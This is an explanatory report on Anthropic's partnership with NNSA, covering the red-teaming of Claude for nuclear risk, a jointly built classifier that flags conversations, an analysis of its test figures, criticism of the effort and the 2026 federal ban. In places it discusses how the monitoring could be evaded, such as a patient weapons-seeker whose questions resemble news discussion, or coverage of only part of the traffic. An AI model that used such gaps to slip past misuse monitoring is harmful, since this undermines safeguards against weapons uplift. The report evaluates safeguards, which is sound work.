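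Anthropic also couldn't set a nuclear limit the way it set the figure of 2.8 for biology. That figure came from its own threat analysis, and it applies to a ratio that needs a control score. For nuclear weapons, NNSA would have to measure both scores and decide how much uplift was too much. That may well be the right arrangement, since NNSA knows far more about weapons. But it would make the agency the effective judge of a private company's product, even though it has no published role in approving releases.

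Fixing a problem would also be harder. In ordinary safety testing for Claude 4, Anthropic's own experts quickly passed their findings to the team training the model, which used them to improve later versions. For nuclear weapons, the most useful training examples would be the dangerous answers themselves, which are what NNSA is least able to share. Anthropic can train Claude to avoid a broad subject, but Claude would then refuse harmless questions too.

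A result for one model also may not apply to another. Anthropic tests several versions of each model during training and has found that some do better on weapons tests while others do better on hacking or independent work. In biology, it runs automated tests on many versions and takes the highest score. Automated tests also let it clear a weaker model by comparing it with a stronger one, as it did with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It has no nuclear tests of its own, so it would have to ask NNSA to test each version or assume that general ability is a good guide to nuclear knowledge. That assumption is reasonable for a smaller model from the same family, but less safe for one trained on different data.

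### What NNSA has said itself

Officials have said more about why NNSA tests AI than about how any model performed. Wendin Smith of its counterterrorism office told Axios in November 2024 that there was a "national security imperative" in testing AI for nuclear and radiological risks.

The Department of Energy's budget request for 2026 makes expertise in testing AI models at the right level of classification a priority for Smith's office. The Trump administration sent the request to Congress in 2025, after the president had revoked the Biden order on AI, so it is good evidence that the government wanted to keep the capability for its own reasons. But the request describes what the department planned and hoped to fund, and it doesn't establish how many models NNSA had tested or what it had found.

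These statements support part of the paragraph in the system cards by confirming that NNSA evaluates advanced AI models and needs classified settings to do it. Only Anthropic has said publicly that the partnership began in February 2024, that it continued through every later model, and that NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance.

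## The jointly built classifier for nuclear conversations

The classifier Anthropic announced on 21 August 2025 is the only product of the partnership that the company has described in any detail. In a post on its research blog, Anthropic explains how the two sides built the tool, gives one set of test figures and recounts a few episodes from its early use. NNSA does not appear to have published its own account, so the figures come only from Anthropic.

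### From red-teaming to a list of warning signs

By spring 2025, NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude, and the two sides moved on from measuring risks to reducing them. Anthropic describes these steps:

1. NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators. These are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development, as opposed to nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
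2. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign.
3. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic (that is, made-up) test prompts, some concerning and some benign.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the test.
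6. Anthropic switched the classifier on for a percentage of Claude's traffic.

NNSA could share a list of warning signs more easily than its test results, because the list could describe worrying conversations without giving any correct answers. Similarly, a pharmacy cashier can learn which purchases to report without learning how to make methamphetamine.

Anthropic writes that NNSA developed the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared" with Anthropic's team, but doesn't name the level. The list was probably unclassified but not for general release, a category the government calls "controlled unclassified information". Anthropic's ordinary staff had to work with the list, and the resulting tool runs on commercial traffic, so the list is unlikely to contain Restricted Data. Neither party has published it.

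Even an unclassified list would reveal which subjects worry the people who design weapons. A more specific list would make a better classifier but would also reveal more. NNSA had to choose how specific to make the list, and outsiders cannot judge that choice without seeing it.

Anthropic also hasn't said what kind of system it built. It might have trained a small model on labelled examples, or given a general-purpose model the list as instructions. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, cites the work while discussing classifiers that "flag keywords", which is probably too simple a description. Reactor engineers and weapons designers share much of their vocabulary, so a keyword filter would struggle to tell them apart, and Anthropic says its tool labels whole conversations.

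The tool's scope is uncertain too. Anthropic mentions only nuclear weapons development, while *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025), a story for the nuclear trade press, adds dirty bombs. The Forum's experts were most worried about the theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear plants. Someone planning either might never ask about weapon design, and Anthropic hasn't said whether the classifier would flag their conversations. The Forum also considers material a bigger obstacle than knowledge, which is part of the argument over whether the classifier is needed.

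### Why both sides needed invented prompts

Testing a classifier requires conversations that are already correctly labelled. The ideal test would use real conversations with Claude, labelled by weapons experts using everything they know. But Anthropic could not give its users' conversations to a national security agency, and NNSA could not give classified material to Anthropic. Anthropic says these restrictions, rather than the technical work, were the hardest part of the project.

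NNSA supplied a few examples, and Anthropic used them to generate many more synthetic prompts, each with an expected label. NNSA could then review prompts that no user had written and give Anthropic a verdict without disclosing classified facts. In FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company generated the prompts instead of taking them from users to protect privacy.

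Checking the label on a question is also safer than checking an answer, because marking a question as concerning doesn't confirm that any statement about weapons is true. A long series of corrections would still gradually reveal where NNSA draws the line.

It is less clear how much expert judgement went into the check. Anthropic writes that NNSA confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Read literally, this only required comparing the scores with the labels, which anyone could do. FedScoop reports that NNSA confirmed whether the classifier's evaluations were correct, which would take a specialist. FedScoop's version is more likely, since Anthropic otherwise had little reason to involve the agency, and Anthropic says it refined the tool using NNSA's feedback.

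Synthetic prompts resemble the examples used to generate them. If NNSA's examples left out some way of asking about weapons, the generated prompts probably did too, and the classifier could score well without being tested on it. Synthetic prompts also tend to be clear-cut. Anthropic acknowledges that its test data contained "clear examples" of harmful and benign exchanges and that real traffic was "more complex and surprising".

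### Working out the test figures

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop reported that Anthropic developed more than 300 prompts to validate the system.

Anthropic hasn't said how many of the prompts were concerning, but the percentages give it away. Since the classifier raised no false alarms, every error was a concerning prompt that it missed. The misses were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then:

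0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning. In a set of 300, that means about 81 benign prompts and 219 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed about 11.

The set probably had slightly more than 300 prompts, because no whole number of misses in a set of exactly 300 gives an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The smallest sets above 300 that fit all the published figures have 12 misses and between 312 and 320 prompts. For example, a set of 231 concerning prompts and 85 benign ones fits. This assumes the published percentages cover the whole set, which Anthropic doesn't state.

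Overall accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that labeled every prompt concerning would have scored 73% on this test, and Anthropic's classifier, unchanged, would have scored 97.4% if half the prompts had been benign. The 96% figure is the only one in Anthropic's short public notice, and it led to some imprecise reporting. TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* reports that the tool spots dangerous prompts with 96% accuracy, but the figure for dangerous prompts alone is 94.8%.

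Axios at first made a more serious mistake, reporting that the classifier had wrongly flagged 5.2% of benign conversations. It later corrected the story to say that the 5.2% were harmful conversations labelled benign. The difference is large because almost all nuclear conversations are benign, and a tool that flagged one in twenty of them would be a nuisance to nuclear engineering classes that used Claude.

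The classifier produced no false positives, but the test included only about 81 benign prompts. A classifier with a true false positive rate of 1% would have about a 44% chance (0.99^81) of producing the same result. That chance falls to 5% at a true rate of about 3.6%, so the test rules out higher rates at the usual 95% confidence level but can't distinguish between lower ones. With 85 benign prompts, the limit would be 3.5%.

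The same uncertainty applies to the detection rate. With about 230 concerning prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%.

These ranges allow only for chance. They hold only if the test prompts were a fair sample of what people ask Claude, which synthetic prompts are not, and if Anthropic measured the final classifier on prompts it had not already used to improve it. Axios reported that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the tool. Developers commonly train on one part of such a set and test on the rest, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it did. If it reused the same prompts, the score overstates how well the classifier works.

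### Why rare threats make most flags false

Anthropic writes that nuclear conversations are "rare but high-stakes". Conversations in which someone is really seeking a weapon must be much rarer, and this changes what a good test score means in practice.

Nobody has published how rare concerning nuclear conversations are, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people hold 100,000 nuclear-related conversations with Claude and 10 of them are concerning. At the published detection rate, the classifier would catch 9 or 10 of those. If its false positive rate is 1%, which is well within what the test allows, it would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 benign conversations. About one in every hundred flagged conversations would then be concerning.

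The result depends almost entirely on the false positive rate:

| Assumed false positive rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 3,600 | 9 or 10 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 or 10 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 or 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 or 10 | 49% |

Half the flags would be correct only if the false-positive rate were about one in 10,000. To show that the classifier was that accurate, Anthropic would have to run about 30,000 benign prompts through it without a false alarm.

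Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure here. A tool that never flagged anything would label 99,990 of the 100,000 conversations correctly, for an accuracy of 99.99%, but it would miss every real case.

The example also gives another reason for using synthetic prompts. If 10 in every 100,000 nuclear conversations were concerning, Anthropic would have had to review more than two million real conversations to collect 219 concerning ones.

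Anthropic could change the balance between misses and false alarms. A classifier like this usually gives each conversation a score and flags those above a cutoff its developers choose. Lowering the cutoff would catch more of the dangerous conversations but also flag more students. A test with no false alarms and a dozen misses suggests a fairly high cutoff, although Anthropic hasn't published one. In the example above, a lower cutoff could add at most one true flag but might add hundreds of false ones.

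### What happened on real traffic

Anthropic reports that the classifier raised false alarms on live traffic when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, flagging some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic doesn't name the events, but the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 fit. If Anthropic meant those strikes, the classifier was already running about two months before the announcement, and no more than a few months after the two sides started building it.

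In the same post, Anthropic suggests that the test result means the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Conversations about the news are a different category, and the synthetic prompts may have included few of them. They are also an especially difficult source of false alarms, because few people ask Claude about nuclear weapons in an ordinary week but many do at once during a crisis.

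Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool, hierarchical summarization, which summarizes flagged conversations and reviews several of the summaries together. A question about an enrichment plant may look ambiguous on its own, but it looks like interest in the news when many similar questions arrive in a week when the plant is making headlines. According to Anthropic, this context allowed the system to correctly identify the conversations as harmless.

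A second stage of this kind can make a classifier useful even if it raises many false alarms. To continue the invented example, if summarization cleared 99% of the 1,000 false flags and kept all the true ones, about 10 false flags would remain beside 9 or 10 true ones, few enough for a person to check. If it cleared 90%, 100 false flags would remain. Anthropic has published neither the number of false flags nor the share that summarization cleared. Both stages might also miss a patient weapons-seeker who asked only questions that resembled news discussion.

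Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches real threats comes from some of its own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work and didn't know the classifier was running. The classifier identified their prompts as potentially harmful.

The classifier's detection of red-team prompts is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect. The red-teamers wrote their prompts for another purpose, so they could not have shaped them to suit the classifier, and Anthropic's engineers could not have tuned it to those prompts. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the prompts the classifier caught or missed. Staff who set out to write alarming prompts may also be easier to spot than someone who wants to go unnoticed. Anthropic gives no example of the classifier catching a real user seeking a weapon. There may have been none to catch,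 or the company may have kept such a case private.

Planted prompts are also almost the only way to measure misses on live traffic. If the classifier missed half of the 10 concerning conversations in the example, Anthropic would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of those five by reading 1,000 unflagged conversations at random. Regular unannounced tests, with the number of hits and misses published, would give far better evidence than the single episode Anthropic describes.

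The classifier also covered only part of Claude's traffic. Anthropic called it an "experimental addition" that monitors "a percentage" of conversations, and Axios described the amount as limited, but neither gave a figure. If the share were 10%, a number chosen only for illustration, the classifier would catch about 9.5% of all concerning conversations. But someone who held 20 concerning conversations would have about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once if Anthropic picks conversations at random. If it picks accounts instead, the classifier would never monitor most users.

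### The classifier flags conversations and does not block them

Several press accounts gave the impression that the classifier stops dangerous conversations. Semafor wrote that it "can block" them. Salem wrote that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations and let benign ones through. TechRadar wrote that anyone asking Claude for a nuclear bomb would not get any blueprints, though it described the classifier itself as flagging conversations.

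Throughout its post, Anthropic describes the classifier as identifying and flagging conversations, and says it uses the tool for "monitoring" traffic. It does not say that the classifier cuts off a conversation or withholds an answer. Its comparison with a spam filter may have caused some of the confusion about whether the classifier blocks conversations, since a spam filter keeps junk out of the inbox. Anthropic also says that the classifier works in real time, which a blocking system would need to do, but a monitoring system can do this too. Journalists could have asked NNSA to settle the point, but Axios, FedScoop, Semafor and Salem quote no official from the agency.

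Claude may still refuse a dangerous request, because Anthropic trains its models to refuse and that training works separately from the classifier. TechRadar's reader who asks for a bomb would therefore probably get no help. But if someone got around the refusals, a flag would only alert Anthropic, not retract Claude's answer.

The difference also changes the effect of a mistake. If the classifier blocked conversations, each of the 1,000 false flags in the invented example would leave a student or journalist without an answer. With flagging alone, the user notices nothing, and most of the burden falls on Anthropic, which has to spend time reviewing the conversation. The user still loses some privacy, since the company's systems, and possibly its staff, look more closely at what a harmless person wrote. Anthropic doesn't say in the post what happens to an account after a confirmed flag, or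 whether it would report the user to NNSA or the police.

It also isn't clear whether the classifier assesses users' messages, Claude's answers, or both. Anthropic refers variously to "queries", "prompts" and "exchanges", and FedScoop describes a tool that detects troubling output from AI systems. A classifier that reads only questions can detect what a user seems to want, but not whether Claude helped. One that also reads answers would have to recognise dangerous content, which is much harder without classified knowledge. Since Anthropic built the tool from signs of concerning conversations and tested it with prompts, it probably relies mainly on what users ask. In that case, the detection rate measures how well Anthropic identifies people asking about weapons, but not how often Claude gave them useful answers.

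### The classifier in 2026

Anthropic does not appear to have published newer test figures for the classifier, a second version of it, or the share of traffic it covers. It has published much more about its defences against chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic commits to maintaining "classifier guards" against those weapons that are at least as robust as its first generation. The policy also allows exemptions for trusted users, which would make little sense if the guards only monitored conversations.

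The system card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, describes the same protections: real-time classifier guards, a bug bounty programme that pays people who find ways around the safeguards, and rapid responses to new methods of evading them. The card covers them under chemical and biological risk, and its table of contents has no nuclear heading.

Anthropic has therefore made no comparable commitment for the nuclear classifier. The policy's thresholds no longer cover nuclear weapons, so Anthropic could switch the classifier off without breaking any promise in the policy, though that doesn't mean it has. Anthropic notes in the policy that the document is only one part of its approach to safety and that its acceptable use rules cover other risks. A tool for spotting misuse would naturally fall under those rules.

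Anthropic still appeared to be working on nuclear misuse in July 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that it was recruiting analysts to keep its AI from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Such analysts could write the rules a classifier applies or review what it flags, but the hiring doesn't establish that the 2025 tool was still running.

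Anthropic has not reported any nuclear cases since. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, none of them nuclear weapons. The report contains only selected cases, and Anthropic would have good reason to leave out a nuclear one, so the lack of one is weak evidence that nobody attempted nuclear misuse.

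## The dispute over what the tests and the classifier prove

In October 2025, two months after Anthropic announced the classifier, WIRED published an article on whether the company's plan would work. The main critic in the article was Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. According to the institute's short notice about the article, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Khlaaf sees Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb as both a magic trick and "security theater".

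### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf's reasoning runs in four steps:

1. A language model is only as good as its training data, so a model that never trained on sensitive nuclear material will show no dangerous nuclear knowledge.
2. Claude never trained on such material.
3. NNSA's testers would therefore have found nothing alarming whether their questions were good or bad, and a clean result says little about the quality of the probing.
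4. The classifier came out of that probing, so it rests on weak ground.

The institute concludes more bluntly in its notice that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Khlaaf can consider the classifier both moot and weak, since it might be unnecessary for today's Claude and inadequate for a later model that has such secrets.

Nothing public suggests that anyone gave Claude secret files. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. But the internet may contain secrets that someone leaked or released by mistake. DOE forbids cleared people to comment on suspected Restricted Data in open literature, which suggests that some has appeared there. So a few secrets could have reached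 Claude without Anthropic knowing.

Khlaaf also assumes that the tests found nothing worrying, though neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said so. Claude stayed on sale, so NNSA probably found nothing it considered an emergency, but some of the answers may still have worried the testers.

The step from the tests to the classifier is the weakest in the argument. NNSA knows a good deal from its work against proliferation about what a bomb-maker would ask, whether or not Claude can answer. A year of red-teaming could also have taught its staff how people steer a long conversation with a chatbot, even if every answer was useless. Its list of risk indicators could therefore be good even if the tests found no dangerous knowledge in Claude.

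If Claude can't help build a nuclear weapon, though, the classifier is less useful, because flagging a conversation would not keep any knowledge from the user. It might still identify someone who was trying to build a weapon.

### What the replies answer

WIRED's article also questioned whether chatbots matter here at all, since the basic science of nuclear weapons is 80 years old and states have built them without a chatbot's help. On this view, the hard part is getting the material. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* (February 2025) similarly notes that access to fissile material and to the plants that make it is tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, goes further in its *Grok 4 model card* (2025). The company doesn't test for nuclear or radiological capabilities, and it cites the strength of existing nonproliferation controls when it rates the risk of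 malicious use as low.

The history of state programmes is weaker evidence about small groups, because states could hire large numbers of scientists and engineers, and AI might stand in for some of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) argues that language models may soon substitute for the skilled staff needed to design a bomb and conceal the work. Its formal model compares a proliferator's ability to hide with other countries' ability to detect. In its simulations, AI might improve concealment steadily while detection improves in steps, so uncertainty about who is building what grows. The simulations show what would follow if AI helped in this way, but they don't measure whether any existing model can.

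Anthropic replied to its critics that the work prepares for future models. It had given the same reason in its August post, which said it needed to "keep a close eye" on models as they become more capable. This answers the charge that the classifier is moot, because a safeguard can be worth building before anyone needs it. Anthropic had also estimated when the danger would arrive. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post from the university's technology policy centre, quotes the company writing in October 2024 that it had warned about a year earlier of real cyber and CBRN risks within two to three years, and that it now believed those risks were substantially closer. The earlier warning covered late 2025 to late 2026.

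The reply doesn't answer Khlaaf's point about clean results and, if anything, makes it more pressing. To catch the first model that knows too much, the testers need good enough questions, and trying those questions on models that know little can't show that they are good enough. The reply also holds only if testing continues, and in 2026 Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from its thresholds.

NNSA replied by pointing to its expertise in nuclear and radiological security. This partly answers the doubt about the probing. NNSA's decades of work on weapons are good evidence that its testers would recognise a dangerous answer, which a clean result alone can't show. But getting a model to reveal everything it has learned is a different skill, and AI companies have practised it more than weapons laboratories have. NNSA's expertise also doesn't show whether Claude had anything to reveal.

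### Whether public sources are enough

The central question in the dispute is therefore whether a model needs secret training data to be dangerous. If a model can work out sensitive conclusions from public sources, keeping secrets out of its training data isn't enough, and somebody has to test it.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a "below-average" physics student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. According to Princeton CITP, the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute. The case shows that public sources can lead to a document that the government treats as secret, but not that the design would have worked, since the law covers weapon designs whether or not they work and nobody built this one.

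Experts who advise governments tend to lean toward Khlaaf's view. For *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), a study funded by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists, with between 20 and 42 answering each nuclear question. Bajema, a former adviser to NNSA, and Zarka write that the science is "rather simple and well documented" in open literature, which AI can easily mine, but that the details of weapon design are much harder to obtain. Most respondents thought the shortage of data, the need for hands-on skill and the secrecy around weapons production would limit what AI could add. Bajema and Zarka note that novices struggle to tell a model's correct answers from its invented ones.

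They make an exception for models that master the basic laws of physics, which they think could expand AI's role dramatically. Such a model could calculate some of what the secret documents contain without having read them. That possibility is the main weakness in the claim that a model is only as good as its training data. The claim fits a model that mostly repeats what it has read better than one that can reason through a new problem, and Anthropic says its September 2026 model is better than its predecessors at novel mathematical and scientific reasoning.

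#### OpenAI's question sets

In February 2025, OpenAI tested its models on two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. One has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, focused on topics relevant to nonproliferation. The other has 87 harder questions that require expert knowledge, connections between fields and extra calculations. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, the questions can't be found online, so a model could not have memorised them.

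Deep research, a tool that browses the web before it answers, scored highest, with 77% on the general set and 74% on the expert set. GPT-4.5 beat the older GPT-4o by 9 points on the expert set, or about eight questions.

These scores suggest that a model can answer many specialist nuclear questions from open sources, including some that require it to combine several fields. They don't show how dangerous the models were. OpenAI gives no expert score for comparison, though it does for several of its biology tests. Multiple-choice questions also let a model recognise a right answer it could not have produced. The question sets are small, so a score of 74% on 87 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the 3-point lead that deep research had over OpenAI's o1 model on the general set could easily be due to chance.

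OpenAI also says that it used no classified information or Restricted Data. It concluded that the models could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but added that this judgement was "limited by what we can test" and that a full evaluation would require working with DOE. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, is here making a case close to Anthropic's for working with NNSA. OpenAI's tests are nearly two years old and cover much weaker models than those on sale now.

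#### Amazon's trial with novices

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues measured uplift directly. Amazon staff and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 non-experts, who wrote attack plans from the viewpoint of an invented attacker. One group worked with only a search engine and other public tools, and another had an unreleased AI model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plans with it on the second. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

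Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of the scoring scale and by more than chance would explain. The model had to do so both for people who started with it and for people who used it to revise.

| Type of weapon | Plans written or revised with the model | Share rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
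| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The chemical result shows why an expert-sounding answer proves little about how much a model helps. Experts gave high ratings to most of the plans made with the model, but people without it did nearly as well.

The nuclear result seems to give Khlaaf's side only limited support, because the trial covered only part of the problem. Participants had to plan how to acquire nuclear material and smuggle it across a border, but they did not have to design a weapon, where secret information matters most. They had taken no more than two courses in nuclear science, so the trial can't show how much the model would help a trained engineer.

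The radiological result is the best published evidence against Khlaaf's premise. Nothing suggests that Amazon trained the model on secret data, yet the model gave novices help that they did not get from public tools. In response, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filter, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model was below the thresholds when they tested it again. The finding applies only partly to nuclear weapons, because planning a radiological attack probably depends much less on government secrets. It also rests on experts' judgments of plans that nobody carried out.

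#### The comparison with biology

The answer can change quickly, as it has in biology. In February 2025 outside experts found that OpenAI's deep research could connect scattered sources of biological knowledge and apply them in new ways, but they judged none of its answers both novel and feasible. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

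Training data without state secrets was evidently enough for that. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because biologists publish most of what they learn, while the law has kept weapon designs out of the literature since 1946. A model would therefore have more gaps to fill by reasoning about nuclear weapons. The public doesn't know whether current models can fill them, because no published test measures this. Some companies do little or no testing for nuclear risk. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite*, for instance, describes Amazon's automated CBRN tests for a smaller model, and the question sets it names cover only biology and chemistry.

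The published evidence is enough to reject the broad claim that a model without secret training data can't be dangerous, but not the narrower claim that such a model can't help design a nuclear weapon.

### What a clean or a worrying result would show

A made-up example shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that a model can give dangerous nuclear help. A thorough test would catch such a model 90% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. Either test would also raise a false alarm over 5% of harmless models, perhaps because a grader mistook textbook knowledge for something worse. After the test, the chance that the model is dangerous would be:

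| | Thorough test | Careless test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean result | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Worrying result | 67% | 31% |

A clean result is reassuring only to the extent that the test was thorough. The public doesn't know how thorough NNSA's tests were, because neither the agency nor Anthropic has disclosed the number of testers, their hours or their prompts. Khlaaf is right on this point, whether or not she is right about training data.

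The starting estimate of the risk matters just as much. Someone who accepts her view of training data might put the chance that Claude is dangerous at one in a thousand. They would learn almost nothing from a clean result, and a worrying result from the thorough test would still leave the chance below 2%. They would reasonably suspect a grading error first. Someone who starts at 10% would read the same result as a serious warning, so publishing only a pass or fail would not settle the dispute.

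A worrying result that held up on a second look would have two likely explanations. Claude might have worked out the answer from public sources, or its training data might have contained a secret leaked onto the internet. NNSA would struggle to tell which, because it would have to search Anthropic's training data for the secret without telling the company's uncleared staff what to look for. The difference would matter to Anthropic, which could filter out a leaked document but could not easily remove a model's ability to reason about physics.

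A flagged answer might be secret without being useful to a bomb-maker. A worrying test result would show that Claude needed safeguards, but not whether the classifier was good.

### Trusting the secret criteria

WIRED's article also raised the objection that outsiders must trust whoever writes the secret criteria. NNSA wrote the classifier's criteria and, according to FedScoop, also checked the tool's answers, so a gap in the criteria could go unnoticed at both stages.

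Anthropic can't fill the gap in the list of indicators because it doesn't know enough to notice what is missing. The users it monitors are in a worse position, since a physics student whose conversation matches an indicator can't find out that it did or argue that the indicator is too broad.

The list of indicators can't be published because it is secret, but weapons scientists who had the necessary clearances and no part in writing it could still test the classifier. They could write their own prompts and report only how many the classifier caught. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has described a review of this kind. OpenAI's questions, by contrast, come from a named academic outside the government, whose qualifications anyone can judge, but they can't cover the classified part of the subject.

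Khlaaf also worried that such partnerships could give private companies access to the government's nuclear data. The known details of this partnership give little support to that concern, because Anthropic put Claude on the government's computers and NNSA sent back only information that uncleared staff could see.

The worry makes more sense as a warning about later arrangements, and it is more consistent with Khlaaf's main argument than it first seems. She thinks today's Claude is harmless because it has never trained on nuclear secrets. If a partnership led a company to train a model on them, that reason would no longer hold, and the classifier would have something to guard. Anthropic's and NNSA's replies don't address this. Bajema and Zarka describe a related danger that would exist even if no company misused anything. As weapons programmes digitise their records and bring AI into their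 work, they give attackers more to steal, and AI may help them steal it.

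## The 2026 federal ban on Anthropic and the fate of the partnership

In early March 2026, NNSA ordered Anthropic to stop work, which put in doubt the testing on which the company's defence of the classifier depends. The order resulted from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, in which NNSA had no visible part. A federal judge later ruled the Energy Department's orders unlawful, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said whether the nuclear testing resumed.

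### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Defense agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous killing reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon answered that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic replied in court that it cannot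 reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this.

One of the arguments concerned nuclear weapons, though not NNSA's tests. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the standoff came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

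Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

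### NNSA's stop-work orders

An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that, as the president had directed, DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Salem's article brought up the classifier, but the statement didn't mention it or the testing.

By the time the article appeared on 6 March, NNSA had probably gone further. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco, drew on government files showing that NNSA had told its teams to "pause work" it funded "where Anthropic's AI model or AI capability is being used". NNSA had also sent Anthropic "stop-work" orders. Lin gives no date for these steps but lists them among actions other agencies took on 2 and 3 March.

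The files are better evidence than most of what the public knows about the partnership, because they record what NNSA did at the time and neither party wrote them for publicity. Agencies normally send stop-work orders to contractors, to halt work under an agreement without ending it, so NNSA probably had at least one formal contract with Anthropic in early 2026.

Lin's summary doesn't make clear which work stopped. The orders to Anthropic could have covered red-teaming, work on the classifier, or supplying Claude for the laboratories' own research. The instruction to NNSA's teams is broad enough to include red-teaming, since nobody can test Claude without using it. If any tests were under way that week, they most likely stopped. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published earlier in February, still described NNSA's evaluations in the present tense.

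### Using Claude and testing Claude

The president's order did not distinguish between two kinds of work. In one, DOE staff used Claude as a tool. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reports that Claude was available at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people. In its wider scientific partnership with the department, Anthropic had also proposed that Claude draw on fifty years of DOE research to find patterns and suggest new experiments. People who work this way depend on Claude's answers, so a government that distrusts Anthropic has a reason to switch to a similar model from another company.

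NNSA's red-teamers want to know what Claude would tell someone trying to build a bomb. That matters even if no official uses Claude, because the public does, and it was still on sale to everyone outside the government after 27 February. Switching to another supplier would not help, since a test of OpenAI's model reveals little about what Anthropic's model knows.

The Pentagon complained, through Michael, that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. If so, that is a good reason not to rely on Claude in battle, and an equally good reason to let weapons experts examine it on an isolated computer.

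Still, a ban on using Claude could also end the testing of it. Trump's order made no exception for security tests, and he added that the government would "not do business with them again". An NNSA manager who wanted to continue would have had to read an exception into a presidential order while other agencies were rushing to comply. The day after the order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the separate agency that licenses power reactors, refused a request to authorize a Claude model. State Department staff were told to cancel everything "ASAP", "[p]er POTUS". No statute required NNSA to test commercial models, and Trump had already revoked the Biden order that came closest to requiring it.

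The ban also threatened the cloud service through which NNSA had accessed Claude. Amazon ran that service and also sells cloud services to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made Amazon choose between its Pentagon business and its dealings with Anthropic.

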